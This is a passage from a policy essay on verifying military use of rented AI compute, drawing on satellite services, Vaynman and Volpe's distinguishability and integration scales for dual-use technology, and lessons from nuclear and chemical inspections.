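The officer could ask for the customer records that the remote access rule depends on, but the operator wrote those records, and BIS could request them by email. A visit is still useful for checking the number of chips, because the officer would see empty racks if the operator had sold half its servers to smugglers.

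### Satellites as a rented service

Among commercial services, satellites are probably the closest parallel to rented compute. A private company owns the expensive equipment, customers pay for access, and some of those customers are armed forces. The satellite provider also sees more of what its customers do than a cloud company that rents out bare machines does.

A company that sells satellite images has to know which locations its customers want to see. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety, a Chinese satellite company, for supplying radar images of places in Ukraine to a Russian technology firm. The Treasury said the images had helped the Wagner mercenary group fight there. The customer was nominally civilian, but a seller can infer a good deal about the purpose of an order for images of a battlefield. An order to rent eight H100 chips doesn't give the provider comparable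 information about how they will be used.

Satellite internet providers know roughly where their customers are, because the network has to direct a signal to each dish. In Ukraine, location alone could not show SpaceX which army was using a Starlink dish, because both armies had dishes close to the same front line. Russian forces had obtained theirs through intermediaries. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved dishes, and unregistered ones in Ukraine stopped working.

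Ukraine's government could vouch for the people using dishes in its territory, so SpaceX didn't have to work out what each dish was for. A similar list for rented compute would need a trusted body to vouch for customers in dozens of countries, including companies that have good reasons to keep their work private. The approach might suit a small group of sensitive customers, such as universities with defence laboratories, better than all of a cloud provider's customers.

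### Two scales for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states manage to control some dual-use technologies but not others. They place each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers make them differently, whether users keep them in different places, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more.

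Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. An inspector who looks at a widely used technology may learn about many other things, so states are less willing to allow inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the scales to 24 technologies, some of which change position over time, which gives 29 cases. The pattern is roughly this:

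| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with varied checks | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited or no inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology: no new agreements |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". Of the five cases in it, only biological weapons are covered by an agreement, and that agreement has no inspectors. Chemicals fall outside the dead zone because chemical weapons have a narrow role in armed forces, even though chemicals are used throughout civilian industry.

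The best evidence that technology, and not just politics, affects whether states can agree on arms control comes from the late 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, but in the same period they failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Those talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 damaged overall relations.

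The evidence for the dead zone is thinner. It comes from only five cases, so each one matters a lot. One of them is motor vehicles, and verification is unlikely to have been the main reason states never limited those. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about technologies they leave out, such as microprocessors, where states have had little to gain from mutual limits.

Vaynman and Volpe exclude microprocessors, so they don't place rented compute on their scales, but its position is easy to work out. It scores near the bottom on distinguishability, because an army and a hospital can use the same model of chip, the same training software and the same building, and converting a server from one use to the other takes as long as loading a new file. It is also highly integrated into both armed forces and the economy, and an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour. Low distinguishability and high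 integration put rented compute firmly in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up there too, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

That seems too strong for compute, because a technology's position can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. It wanted inspections because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft from well-known sites with different rockets. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Moving military work into declared military data centres would similarly make it easier to tell military computing from civilian computing. But governments would have to choose to do this, because nothing in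 the engineering of AI chips pushes armies out of commercial data centres, whereas rockets diverged largely for engineering reasons.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour instead of possession. States would watch for forbidden acts, such as a particular kind of attack. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states could then respond only after the harm is done. Whether an army rents its chips would also hardly matter, since a rule on how it selects targets applies equally to rented chips, its own chips and officers working from maps.

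### What carries over to chips

Declarations would work well for rented computing power, as long as inspectors can compare them with something else. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was useful even though it was false, because each correction gave inspectors something new to check. A provider's declaration of its chips, customers and hours could be useful in the same way.

Random inspection would also work for rented computing, though inspectors would sample records rather than catch people at work. The OPCW inspects some kinds of site far more often than others, a practice worth copying too. Inspectors could frequently check data centres that rent to defence contractors and only rarely check those that mainly serve video games.

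Supply-chain tracking should work better for chips than for chemicals. Chemical shipments are recorded by weight, which two governments may measure or record differently, while each advanced AI chip has its own serial number and comes from one of a handful of companies. But tracking a chip only leads inspectors as far as the data centre. To track the computing time sold from there, they would need a second set of records in which providers report the hours they sold and customers report the hours they bought. Resellers would have to report both.

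Nuclear inspectors rely on physical residue, which has no natural equivalent in computing. Traces of plutonium revealed North Korea's earlier work, but a server that trained a targeting model last month may hold no trace of it once the provider has wiped the disks and rented the machine to somebody else. The remaining evidence is logs, which people can delete or alter. The traffic recorders that Cankaya and colleagues propose are meant to create an artificial residue by keeping fingerprints of data.

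Nuclear inspectors can also rely on a critical quantity. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, whoever builds it, so inspectors can set a threshold and tolerate small losses below it. Computing has no threshold below which military work becomes impossible. The amount a job needs depends on the task, the data and which free model the customer starts from. A threshold of 10^26 operations identifies very large AI models, but smaller amounts of computing can also be useful to an army.

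Rented compute is easier to control than nuclear or chemical material in one respect, because the customer never possesses the chips. If a state diverts 8 kg of plutonium, it has the material, and inspectors can only report the loss. A compute provider can record every hour of use and end access in minutes, without visiting a site or winning a vote in an international council. Microsoft, for example, ended an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services. Ending access is most effective against long-running work, such as an intelligence system that an army uses every day, but it comes too late if an engineer has already downloaded the finished model.
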